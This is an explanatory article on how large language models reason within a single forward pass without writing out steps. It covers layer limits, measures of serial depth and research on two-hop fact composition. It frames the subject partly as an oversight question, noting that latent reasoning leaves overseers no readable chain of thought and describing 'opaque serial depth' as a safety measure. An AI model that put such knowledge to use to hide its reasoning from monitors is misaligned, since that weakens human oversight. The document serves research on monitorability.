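# Single-Pass Reasoning in Large Language Models: Why AI Labs May Rely on It More, and How It Is Obtained

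## What happens in one forward pass

Single-pass reasoning, sometimes called latent or instinctive reasoning, is the ability of a large language model to solve a multi-step problem inside its neural network, without writing out any steps before the answer. In the more familiar method, called chain of thought (CoT), the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and each new piece of text builds on the text already there. In the early 2020s, models seemed to need those written steps for most multi-step problems. That has changed, most sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Without written steps, it can answer some chained questions that OpenAI's previous model mostly gets wrong under the same conditions.

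Researchers disagree about what causes single-pass reasoning and whether AI labs should want more of it. A model that answers without writing out its reasoning is faster, but it gives its overseers no reasoning to read. Both disputes depend on what a network can do in a single forward pass, which is one run from the input text to a prediction of the next piece of text.

### Tokens, layers and the running vector

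Before the network runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or special characters. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, an online tool for looking inside open models, shows how the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is split for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google DeepMind model. The first token marks the start of the text, and the nine words and the colon each get one token.

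The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,152 of them in Gemma 3 1B, a later small model). This vector travels up through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96. Each layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds its result back in:

vector after layer *n* = vector before layer *n* + attention result + MLP result

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After each layer, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A layer's result stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

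The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term in the sum processes each token position separately, and the MLP seems to store much of what a model has memorised. The attention term moves information between positions, and in models of this type only from earlier positions to later ones. So the vector above "is" can receive information from the vector above "Dallas", but not the reverse.

After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

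### Why the layers run out

Layer 12 can use what layer 11 computed at its own position or an earlier one, but not what layer 30 will compute. A step that needs another step's result therefore has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper on when models can do without a chain of thought, puts the limit at L steps for a network of L layers. Moving a result to another position also uses up a layer.

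One layer can do many independent steps in parallel, but a step that needs the result of an earlier one has to happen in a later layer. So the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can do in a chain. A hop is one lookup or inference in such a chain.

A 96-layer model can do fewer than 96 hops in one forward pass, because a hop takes more than one layer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites work that found that even a single lookup goes through several stages in different layers. The number of layers per hop has to be measured, and the architecture does not require it to be the same in every model.

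### The capital of the state that contains Dallas

Take the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. It has two hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In simplified form, a single pass could go like this:

1. At the position of "Dallas", early layers add facts about the city to the running vector, among them that it lies in Texas.
2. At the final position, "is", other layers pick up from the word "capital" that the name of a capital should come next.
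3. Attention copies "Texas" from the Dallas position to the final one.
4. A higher layer, which now finds "Texas" and "capital" in the same vector, adds "Austin", and the top of the network turns that into the predicted token.

There is decent evidence that a model can do something like multi-step reasoning in one forward pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept a person can name, and found a route from Dallas features to Texas features to features that promote the word "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. When they suppressed the Texas features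 and switched on California features taken from a matching question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

That swap is convincing because a model that had only memorised the whole sentence would have no Texas step to replace. But Lindsey and colleagues also found that, even in this textbook example, the model uses a direct association that skips the state alongside the two-step route. They studied a more readable stand-in for the real network, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result shows that two-hop reasoning can happen within a pass, but not how often it does.

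Open models show the same order of events. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) first decodes the intermediate entity at about layer 8 on average and the final answer at about layer 17. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues argue that some failures occur because the second lookup starts after the layers that hold the fact it needs.

Suppose the model instead writes out both steps: "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." In the pass that produces the first "Texas", it only has to look up which state Dallas is in. "Texas" then becomes an input token whose vector enters at the first layer, so the pass that produces "Austin" can use every layer to look up the capital. The two lookups no longer have to fit in sequence within a single pass. The model could handle a chain of ten lookups the same way if it wrote out each intermediate result.

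In a standard transformer, the architecture described here and used by nearly all large language models, information from late layers can reach early layers only through a written token. This is the core of the argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). Later passes can still read the vectors of earlier positions, but each layer sees only what the layer below it produced, so reading them doesn't increase the number of steps the model can take in sequence without writing a token.

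A token also carries only part of what the vector held back to the first layer, as *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) points out. Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, so the choice of one token conveys at most 18 bits, while its running vector of 1,152 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 18,432. Writing a token lets the model start again at the first layer but discards nearly everything else in the vector, which is one reason a model might do better by keeping a short chain of steps within one pass.

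### Longer prompts and longer answers

Suppose someone pads the Dallas question with filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 100. Each added token gets its own column of vectors, so the network does far more computation in total. But every column has the same number of layers, so layer 10 above the hundredth token still has only nine layers beneath it. The extra computation may help with work that splits into parallel parts, such as weighing several candidate answers at once, but it can't make the Texas lookup finish at an earlier layer or add a layer after it.

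An answer longer than one token takes more than one forward pass, because the model produces one token per pass. If the answer is a long number, the first digits are already part of the input when the model computes the last ones. Repeating the question before answering also adds passes, but the copied words give the first layer no new results to use.

A careful test therefore keeps the answer very short. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani tried 24 prompts on GPT-6 Astra. He told the model to give the answer on its first token, and in his published examples he asked for a single word wherever the question allowed it. He also checked that OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. A surname can still take two or three tokens, but the first usually determines which name it will be.

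### How to count serial depth

Serial depth is the number of computations that must happen one after another between input and output. Layer count is only a rough measure of it, because designers disagree about what makes up a layer, and some layers do more in sequence than others. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues at Google DeepMind use circuit depth, a stricter measure from complexity theory. They break the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs each and count the operations in the longest chain.

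Multiplying two numbers costs one step. Adding up *n* numbers costs about log₂ *n* steps, since pairs can be added simultaneously, then pairs of those sums, and so on. Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons, and one output:

- The first four neurons each multiply the input by a weight and apply a simple cutoff function, for 2 steps.
- The next four each multiply (1), sum four numbers (2) and apply the cutoff (1), for 4 steps.
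- The output multiplies (1) and sums four numbers (2), for 3 steps.

The total is 9. The same procedure gives 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. These are upper bounds, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit equivalent to a given network.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "opaque serial depth" for how much serial computation a model can do between two points that a person can read. Each written token restarts the count, so a thousand-token chain of thought has a very large total serial depth but no more opaque serial depth than a single forward pass.

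Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, allow more work in each elementary operation and offer a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the running vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per vector and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. The detailed count is 1,954. DeepMind's figure for the same model is more than twice as high, so depth figures are hard to compare without knowing how each was counted. The Redwood paper sensibly recommends that labs with secret architectures report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

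Under the formula, doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only one step per layer. For Gemma 3 1B, that means 26 steps on top of nearly 2,000.

Size also has a weak effect on depth. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so doubling the depth takes about sixteen times as many. They expect depth to double only every three to four years if training budgets keep growing at their historical pace. A larger model can even be shallower than a smaller one. DeepMind's automatic calculator calculates a depth of 4,096 for a hypothetical 91-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

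A network's depth limits how much sequential work it can do in one pass, but the network may use little of that capacity. For example, about 12,200 of the sequential steps counted for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, come from repeatedly normalising numbers, 16 at a time. This operation involves no learned parameters, and nobody thinks the model uses it to reason.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

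A model could fit more hops into one pass by having more layers or by using fewer layers for each hop. The hypothesis examined here is that larger models and longer training achieve the second, so a model can fit more hops into each pass while its depth stays roughly the same. Sheffield and colleagues' measure would not detect this change, because the depth would not change.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, holds a version of this view. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, needs about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance, and he thinks bigger and better-trained models need a scratchpad less. This fits the hypothesis but is weak support for it. As Raschka says, a model also writes less when it makes fewer false starts, and that would shorten the text even if the model did no more hops in each pass.

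Subramani objects that OpenAI's explanation for Astra, greater intelligence, doesn't identify a mechanism. The objection seems fair, though there are at least two possible mechanisms. A larger network might complete a lookup in fewer layers, or longer training might store copies of the same fact in several layers, so that a late reasoning step can still retrieve it. Experiments would have to confirm either one.

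The rival explanations are these:

- The training data changed, and newer models have seen many more examples in which one fact builds on another.
- Labs changed their training methods, for instance by internalisation, which removes written steps gradually until the model answers without them.
- Labs added serial depth, perhaps with a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once per token.
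- The models take shortcuts, such as a remembered pairing of Dallas with Austin, and do fewer hops than the questions seem to require.
- The test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a problem known as contamination.

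## 2022 to 2024: why models seemed to need written steps

Early in 2022, a team at Google found that large models solve many more word problems when they write out their working first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved examples before each question. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, when the examples gave only the answers, and 56.9% when they also showed the steps. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues had already tried having models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", mainly for problems about programs.

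The gain from writing out steps depended on how many steps a problem took. On one-step arithmetic problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written steps. On a set of multi-step problems, writing out the steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Small models gained nothing, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether written steps helped only by giving the model more tokens to compute on. When they had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, it did about as well as with no steps. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. For these models, the steps had to have content and come before the answer.

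### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A model has the same number of layers however long the question is. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what written steps add. Without them, a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length, if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length.

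Some simple-sounding problems appear to lie outside TC⁰, though this depends on standard conjectures in complexity theory. Examples include working out where each object ends up after a long list of swaps, and deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.

What written steps add depends on how their number grows with *n*, the length of the input:

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
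|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more, if anything |
| About *n* | Also any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one read of the input, such as the swaps |
| About *n*² | Also the one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of *n* = 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10 and *n*² is a million. In theory, therefore, a short chain of thought adds little, and one long enough to add much can take a great deal of compute.

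Merrill and Sabharwal showed what the longer chains can do by constructing a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, for every token it writes. The construction idealises attention and slightly changes how layers normalise their inputs. It proves only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

All this concerns inputs that grow without limit, but real questions have limited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, therefore asked how long an input a given number of layers can handle. The layers can handle surprisingly long inputs because a model can combine swaps in pairs instead of following them one at a time. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement and, in the same layers, combine 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The next layers combine those results in pairs,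 so a list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds.

With this method, a model needs 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers for a list of *n* items, so 32 layers are enough for 64 items and 80 layers for about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and 440,000 because they leave out the rounding.) Their figures for the street-map problem are larger, at 128 points with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80. But I would put little weight on that construction as a guide to real models, because it needs *n*³ blank tokens, over two million for a map of 128 points, and uses some attention heads that can look at later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have.

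Training results on the swap problem come close to the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and measured the longest list each could track with 95% accuracy. By their fitted line, a 6-layer model can track about 23 items and a 24-layer model about 310, and each doubling of the list takes roughly five more layers. Width helped far less, since doubling the length of the running vector from 512 to 1,024 numbers raised a six-layer model's limit only from about 23 items to 30. A larger model therefore gains little on a strictly serial task like this one unless some of the added size goes into layers.

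When a prompt lists all the swaps, a model can combine the last two before it has dealt with the first. To combine "capital of" and "state containing" in the same way, it would need a table that gives the state capital for every city, so it probably has to look up remembered facts like these in order. Two lookups should still fit easily into 32 layers, so the theory can't explain why models of this period failed at two hops.

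### Finding the singer but not his mother

Press and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3 models got many two-hop questions wrong even when they could answer each half separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this "compositionality gap" as the share of examples where a model gets both single steps right but the combination wrong, and confirms that newer models have it too.

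*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked inside models to see which of the two reasoning steps fails. Its prompts had the form "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, whose mother's name is Lula. Researchers call the intermediate item, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. The team built 45,595 such prompts from 52 kinds of fact pair and ran them through three sizes of LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta.

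To test whether a model found the singer, the researchers compared prompts that named different songs. They counted a success if the running vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed more strongly to "Stevie" than it did when the prompt named another song, such as "Thriller". Chance would give a success rate of 50%. At the best layer, the rate was 71% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 72% for 13 billion and 78% for 70 billion.

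To test whether the model used the singer's identity, they adjusted the same vector to point more strongly to Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the prediction moved closer to the one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The best rates were 64%, 65% and 61%, again compared with 50% by chance. A model ten times as large was better at identifying the singer but no better at using his identity to find his mother.

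Yang and colleagues thought this might point to a fundamental limit in the architecture or in pretraining. Three models from one family are weak evidence for that, and the method follows only one route through the network, so the real ability may be greater than it detects. Results also varied widely around the averages. For 12 of the 52 kinds of fact pair, the largest model passed both tests together more than 64% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

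### Questions without shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making both hops. For example, to answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", a model is supposed to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted that year's Games. But her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, so a model could link them directly. It could also ignore her name and guess a country that often hosts the Olympics.

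In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out both shortcuts. They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appear together in a collection of about 4.8 billion public documents. They gave the resulting 7,232 questions to 41 models with instructions not to write out any steps. For each model, they excluded any question that it answered correctly both with and without the subject. The model's score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions where it knows both separate facts.

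GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, scored 7.6%. With written steps it scored 92.8%. The type of bridge entity made an enormous difference:

| Bridge entity | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| University | 58 | too few to compare | too few to compare |
| City | 33 | too few to compare | too few to compare |
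| All | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

A year links the two hops in 96% of the questions, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on that type of question, not two-hop reasoning in general. When the link was a country, these models usually answered correctly without written steps.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because facts about the same country often appear together in the training data. If so, the training data matter more than the number of layers, since both types of question need two hops. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, the bridge entity could be read from the running vector more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This gives their explanation some support, but it shows only where the two-hop reasoning fails and doesn't establish the cause.

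Larger models did only a little better. On questions suitable for both models in a pair, GPT-4o beat its smaller version by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Written steps helped larger models far more.

Shortcuts had inflated earlier results. When the team built a similar test without the safeguards, average scores were about three times as high. For 85% of the questions in the test that Press and colleagues had used, the subject and answer appear together in a single open training corpus.

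For one model, OLMo 7B, the team could inspect all the training text in order. They found 110 usable questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point in training. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it learned the separate facts before the combination. No training sequence contained both the subject and the answer. Even a small model could sometimes combine facts it had learned separately, but it rarely did.

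### Two invented facts, or only one

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided shortcuts by inventing 693 sets of facts about couples and birthplaces. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The team tested the models on the other 243, for which the training data contained only the separate facts, in 30 wordings.

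All four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. For example, they had learned that Russ was married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but they couldn't give the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the steps.

The result changed when only one of the facts was new. The team trained Llama 3 8B on the fact that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, and then asked about Scala's creator, a fact the model could have learned in pretraining. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new fact over 99% of the time and the old one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. That is low, but the model failed to recall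 the second fact in about a third of cases. Because its training data can't have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, this is better evidence of two hops in one pass than any score on questions about real people.

Llama 3 8B also beat chance when both invented facts were in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues reasonably conclude from the contrast that tests with real facts can overstate a model's reasoning ability, while tests with invented facts can understate it.

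### Hopping too late

One explanation for the failures is that the model finds the bridge entity too late. Suppose a model stores the capital of Texas only in layers 10 to 15. It can look up the capital if it works out "Texas" by layer 8, but not if it does so at layer 20, because the layers with the answer have already run and a single pass can't go back to them.

Biran and colleagues, who proposed this account, tested it on questions that a model had got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They copied the running vector from a later layer, put it back in at an earlier one and let the network continue. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and on which token they patched. It runs the vector through layers the model has already used, without adding new facts. Looped transformers are based on the same idea.

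The range probably overstates how often lateness is the problem. Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any combination of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 780 ways to pick a later layer and an earlier one, so some rescues could be luck. The timing evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 9 when the model answered correctly and at about layer 12 when it didn't. In LLaMA 2 13B, there was almost no difference.

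Balesni and colleagues tested the account more directly by training the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into the layers above. The model still failed, even with the facts in the right order. They also point out that if facts sat in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, so a model whose only problem was order would succeed on those. Recalling the first fact too late may therefore explain some failures with natural facts, but not a complete failure with invented ones.

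They suggest another cause. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. The two internal forms may not match, so the result of the first lookup can't start the second. Writing the name down solves this, because the output then becomes an input. The mismatch might be smaller for something like Scala, which appears in both roles many times in training, but Balesni and colleagues don't explain the difference between their two results.

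A later finding is harder to explain if models take one hop after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) gave two small open models questions of up to four hops and recorded the layer at which each entity could first be read from the running vector. With two hops, the entities became readable in the expected order. With four hops in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later layers pick one out.

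This is good evidence that the one-hop-per-block-of-layers account doesn't cover longer questions. It is weaker evidence about how models reason, because the answer could also appear before the steps leading to it if the model were using a shortcut. The questions were chosen so that the model knew each separate fact, but it could still have guessed the final answer.

The most direct support for ordered steps is still the Dallas experiment that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025, in which changing the US state represented inside the model changed the capital it named. But the model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin, so a model may both reason in steps and take a shortcut on the same prompt. And because the model answered the Dallas question correctly, the experiment doesn't show whether other questions fail because the first step finishes too late for the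 second to use its result.

### The limits that later models have passed

By the winter of 2025 to 2026, frontier models could answer many two-hop questions, and some longer ones, without written steps. The flat trend that Yang and colleagues saw across three sizes of LLaMA 2 was therefore not a fixed limit of transformers, although this alone doesn't show that greater size caused the improvement. The failure to combine two invented facts wasn't universal either, since small transformers can learn to combine synthetic facts if trained for long enough.

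No model has passed the formal limit, and no standard transformer can. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that this limit applies however a model was trained. Replacing the chain of thought with filler tokens or a repeat of the question reduces accuracy on a sufficiently serial task to what a fixed-depth circuit can achieve. For long lists of rearrangements of five objects, that accuracy is no better than guessing. Small transformers trained on the task behaved as predicted, and the accuracy of open reasoning models given the same task in words also fell to the level of guessing without their chains of thought.

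The same paper reports that, on competition maths, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did no harm, but shuffling its individual tokens was as harmful as erasing it. However, nobody knows the formal limit for competition maths, and these models had learned to reason in writing. Their losses show how much they relied on the chain, but a model of the same depth might need it less if it had been trained to answer at once.

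## 2024 to 2025: small-model experiments on data, size and longer training

Researchers can train small transformers with half the layers or twice the data to see how their two-hop answers change, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-4o. They invent a world of people and facts, write the whole training set, and train a network from scratch in hours or days. The network is usually built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Researchers then know which facts and combinations the model has seen, and can change the data, model size or training length while keeping the rest fixed.

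### Training long past the point of fit

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 of these basic facts and a sample of the two-hop facts that follow from them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They then tested it on two-hop facts they had left out.

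After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its best score on the new combinations was only 9.2%. With further training, the score was close to 100% after around 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. Reaching that score took more than a thousand passes through the same data at the team's batch size.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues swapped running vectors between different questions and checked whether the answer changed. Early on, the model seemed to have memorised each two-hop fact as a separate item, linking "Barack", "wife" and "born" straight to 1964. During the long extra training, a two-stage circuit formed:

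1. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and place the bridge entity, Michelle, in the running vector above "wife".
2. The layers after that combine Michelle with "born" and look up the second fact.

The intermediate answer, Michelle, could already be read at layer 5 when the model had only just fitted its training data. The second stage developed late. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that LLaMA 2 was better at identifying a singer than at using his identity to find his mother.

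Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each solution must store. In their main run, about 38,000 of the basic facts could appear in two-hop examples, and the training set held 7.2 two-hop facts for each of them. Memorising all of these facts means storing about 312,000 items. The circuit needs at most two copies of each basic fact, one for each stage, or 76,000 items. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. The team confirmed that stronger weight decay makes the jump happen earlier.

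A higher ratio of two-hop to basic facts makes memorising harder, and it also made the jump in accuracy come earlier. At a ratio of 18, the model scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. When the team kept the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the delay before the jump stayed about the same. They concluded that the mix of data matters more than the amount.

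That conclusion seems right for this task, but the ratio of 18 is an extreme case. Each basic fact can start only about 19 usable chains in this world, so training covered roughly 95% of all possible combinations. At a ratio of 7.2 it covered about 38%, so the slow run is the more impressive example of generalisation.

### Facts that never appeared in a chain

The team had kept the other 5% of the basic facts out of all two-hop examples. The model learned each of these facts, but after two million training steps it still scored zero on questions that required combining two of them.

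The circuit suggests that the model fails to combine held-out facts because the second lookup happens in the upper layers, which need their own copy of the second fact. Training does not push the model to store a copy there unless the fact has already served as a second hop. When Wang and colleagues made the lower four layers and the upper four share the same weights, the model did begin to combine the held-out facts, though much more slowly than it did the other facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper, also reports only partial success with a looped transformer. It contrasts this with earlier work in which training on written steps brought accuracy on such questions to nearly 100%.

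The eight-layer model avoided this problem when it could look up the two facts independently. To decide which of two people is older, a model needs both ages, but it can look up each without knowing the other. The eight-layer model learned to do both lookups in its lower layers, and this time it succeeded on held-out facts too. On a harder version, with hundreds of thousands of training facts and no direct statement of the ages in question, it scored 99.3%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to work from facts in the prompt, scored at most 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

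Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, repeated in ordinary English the test of chained facts. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for one group of these people but not the other. The team then trained a GPT-2 model to answer two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group and tested it on everyone else.

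With the best mix of training text, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about new people from the first group and 1% about people from the second. It could still answer 82% of single-fact questions about the second group, so missing knowledge explains little of the gap. A Llama-style model gave almost the same result. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% for both groups.

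The wording of the two-hop statements also mattered. Statements that named the friend left the model at 2%, while statements that omitted the name raised it to 54% in ordinary sentences and 71% in a bare subject-relation-object format. A model therefore doesn't learn to skip a step just by reading text that spells the step out.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that earlier models could complete a chain if only its first fact had never appeared in a chain before, but not if its second fact hadn't. The paper also suggests a remedy. When it presents the basic facts to GPT-2-like models in the position where a second hop would use them, the models can combine facts they have only seen alone. This result would be expected if the upper layers had lacked a copy of the facts. Such a gap might also explain why, in the experiments of Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B could link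 a new fact about Nadia to an old one about Scala but couldn't link two new facts. Pretraining may already have stored the fact about Scala where a second lookup could reach it.

Longer training doesn't reliably help with facts that the model has only seen alone. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) uses two separate worlds of 5,000 basic facts each and trains on 10,000 two-hop sentences from only one of them. Accuracy on chains from the other world can rise early in training and fall late. A developer who waits for grokking in the first world could therefore miss the point when accuracy on the second is highest.

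### How the number of chains grows

Suppose a world has 500 people on five levels, with 100 people on each. Everyone below the top has 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "advisor", and each relation leads to one person on the level above. A question starts with someone on the bottom level. "Who is Jennifer's instructor?" is one of 100 × 20 = 2,000 possible one-hop questions. Asking for the instructor's advisor adds another choice of 20 relations, so there are 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 two-hop questions. Each further hop multiplies the number of questions by 20, while the number of facts stays the same.

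Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, used this world to train a 12-layer GPT-2 model. They gave it all the facts and some of the questions with their answers, then tested it on other questions. They counted a task as learned at 80% accuracy:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
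| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many training questions, the model scored 4.9% at three hops and 6.3% at four. With enough questions, it reached 100% at four hops on a task with 14 million questions it had never seen, so it had clearly learned more than a list of answers.

Yao and colleagues describe the growth in required data as exponential. Three points are too few to establish a curve's shape, and in a smaller world with 10 relations, the number of questions needed grew more slowly, from 4,000 to 20,000 to 80,000. Their follow-up test is more convincing. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned the four-hop task from about 20,000 questions. That restriction cuts the number of possible chains to 40,000, the same as for two hops. The increase in data needed therefore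 came mainly from the number of combinations rather than the extra hops themselves.

Training on easier questions first greatly reduced the amount of data needed. The team started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop ones, and finally four-hop ones. The model then needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Even with the 132,000 easier questions included, the total fell about ninefold. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped only modestly. The team's explanation is that the circuit for the first lookup forms early and later stages build on it, whereas a model trained only on four-hop questions has to form the whole chain at once.

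All of these test questions used facts that also appeared in other training chains. The savings therefore don't show that a graded order would help with facts that appeared in training only on their own.

### Layers per hop, and depth against width

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers, using their smaller world and amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers. The accuracies were:

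| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Five layers were enough for four hops in this small network, whereas in LLaMA 2 13B the answer becomes readable about nine layers after the bridge entity does. Suitable training can therefore greatly reduce the number of layers per hop, as the hypothesis about larger models and longer training requires. But the small network handles only 250 names and has no other task, so it can use nearly all its layers for these hops, which a general-purpose model can't do.

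In the 12-layer model, the hops happened in order. Replacing the information about the first person in the chain had most effect at layer 1, and replacing the second had most effect at layers 2 and 3. Yao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here k is the number of hops, p the number of bits used to store each value, d the length of the running vector and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on which person the question starts with. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer to handle a million hops. The experiment is much better evidence about real models than this bound.

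Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and his collaborators compared depth with width on a different task. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated school-style word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. They shuffled the sentences, included quantities that weren't needed, and used arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. The models trained on problems with up to 21 operations and then faced problems with up to 32. The team built two models at each depth, one with about twice as many parameters as the other. Average accuracy across all the tests was:

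| Layers | Smaller model | Larger, wider model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
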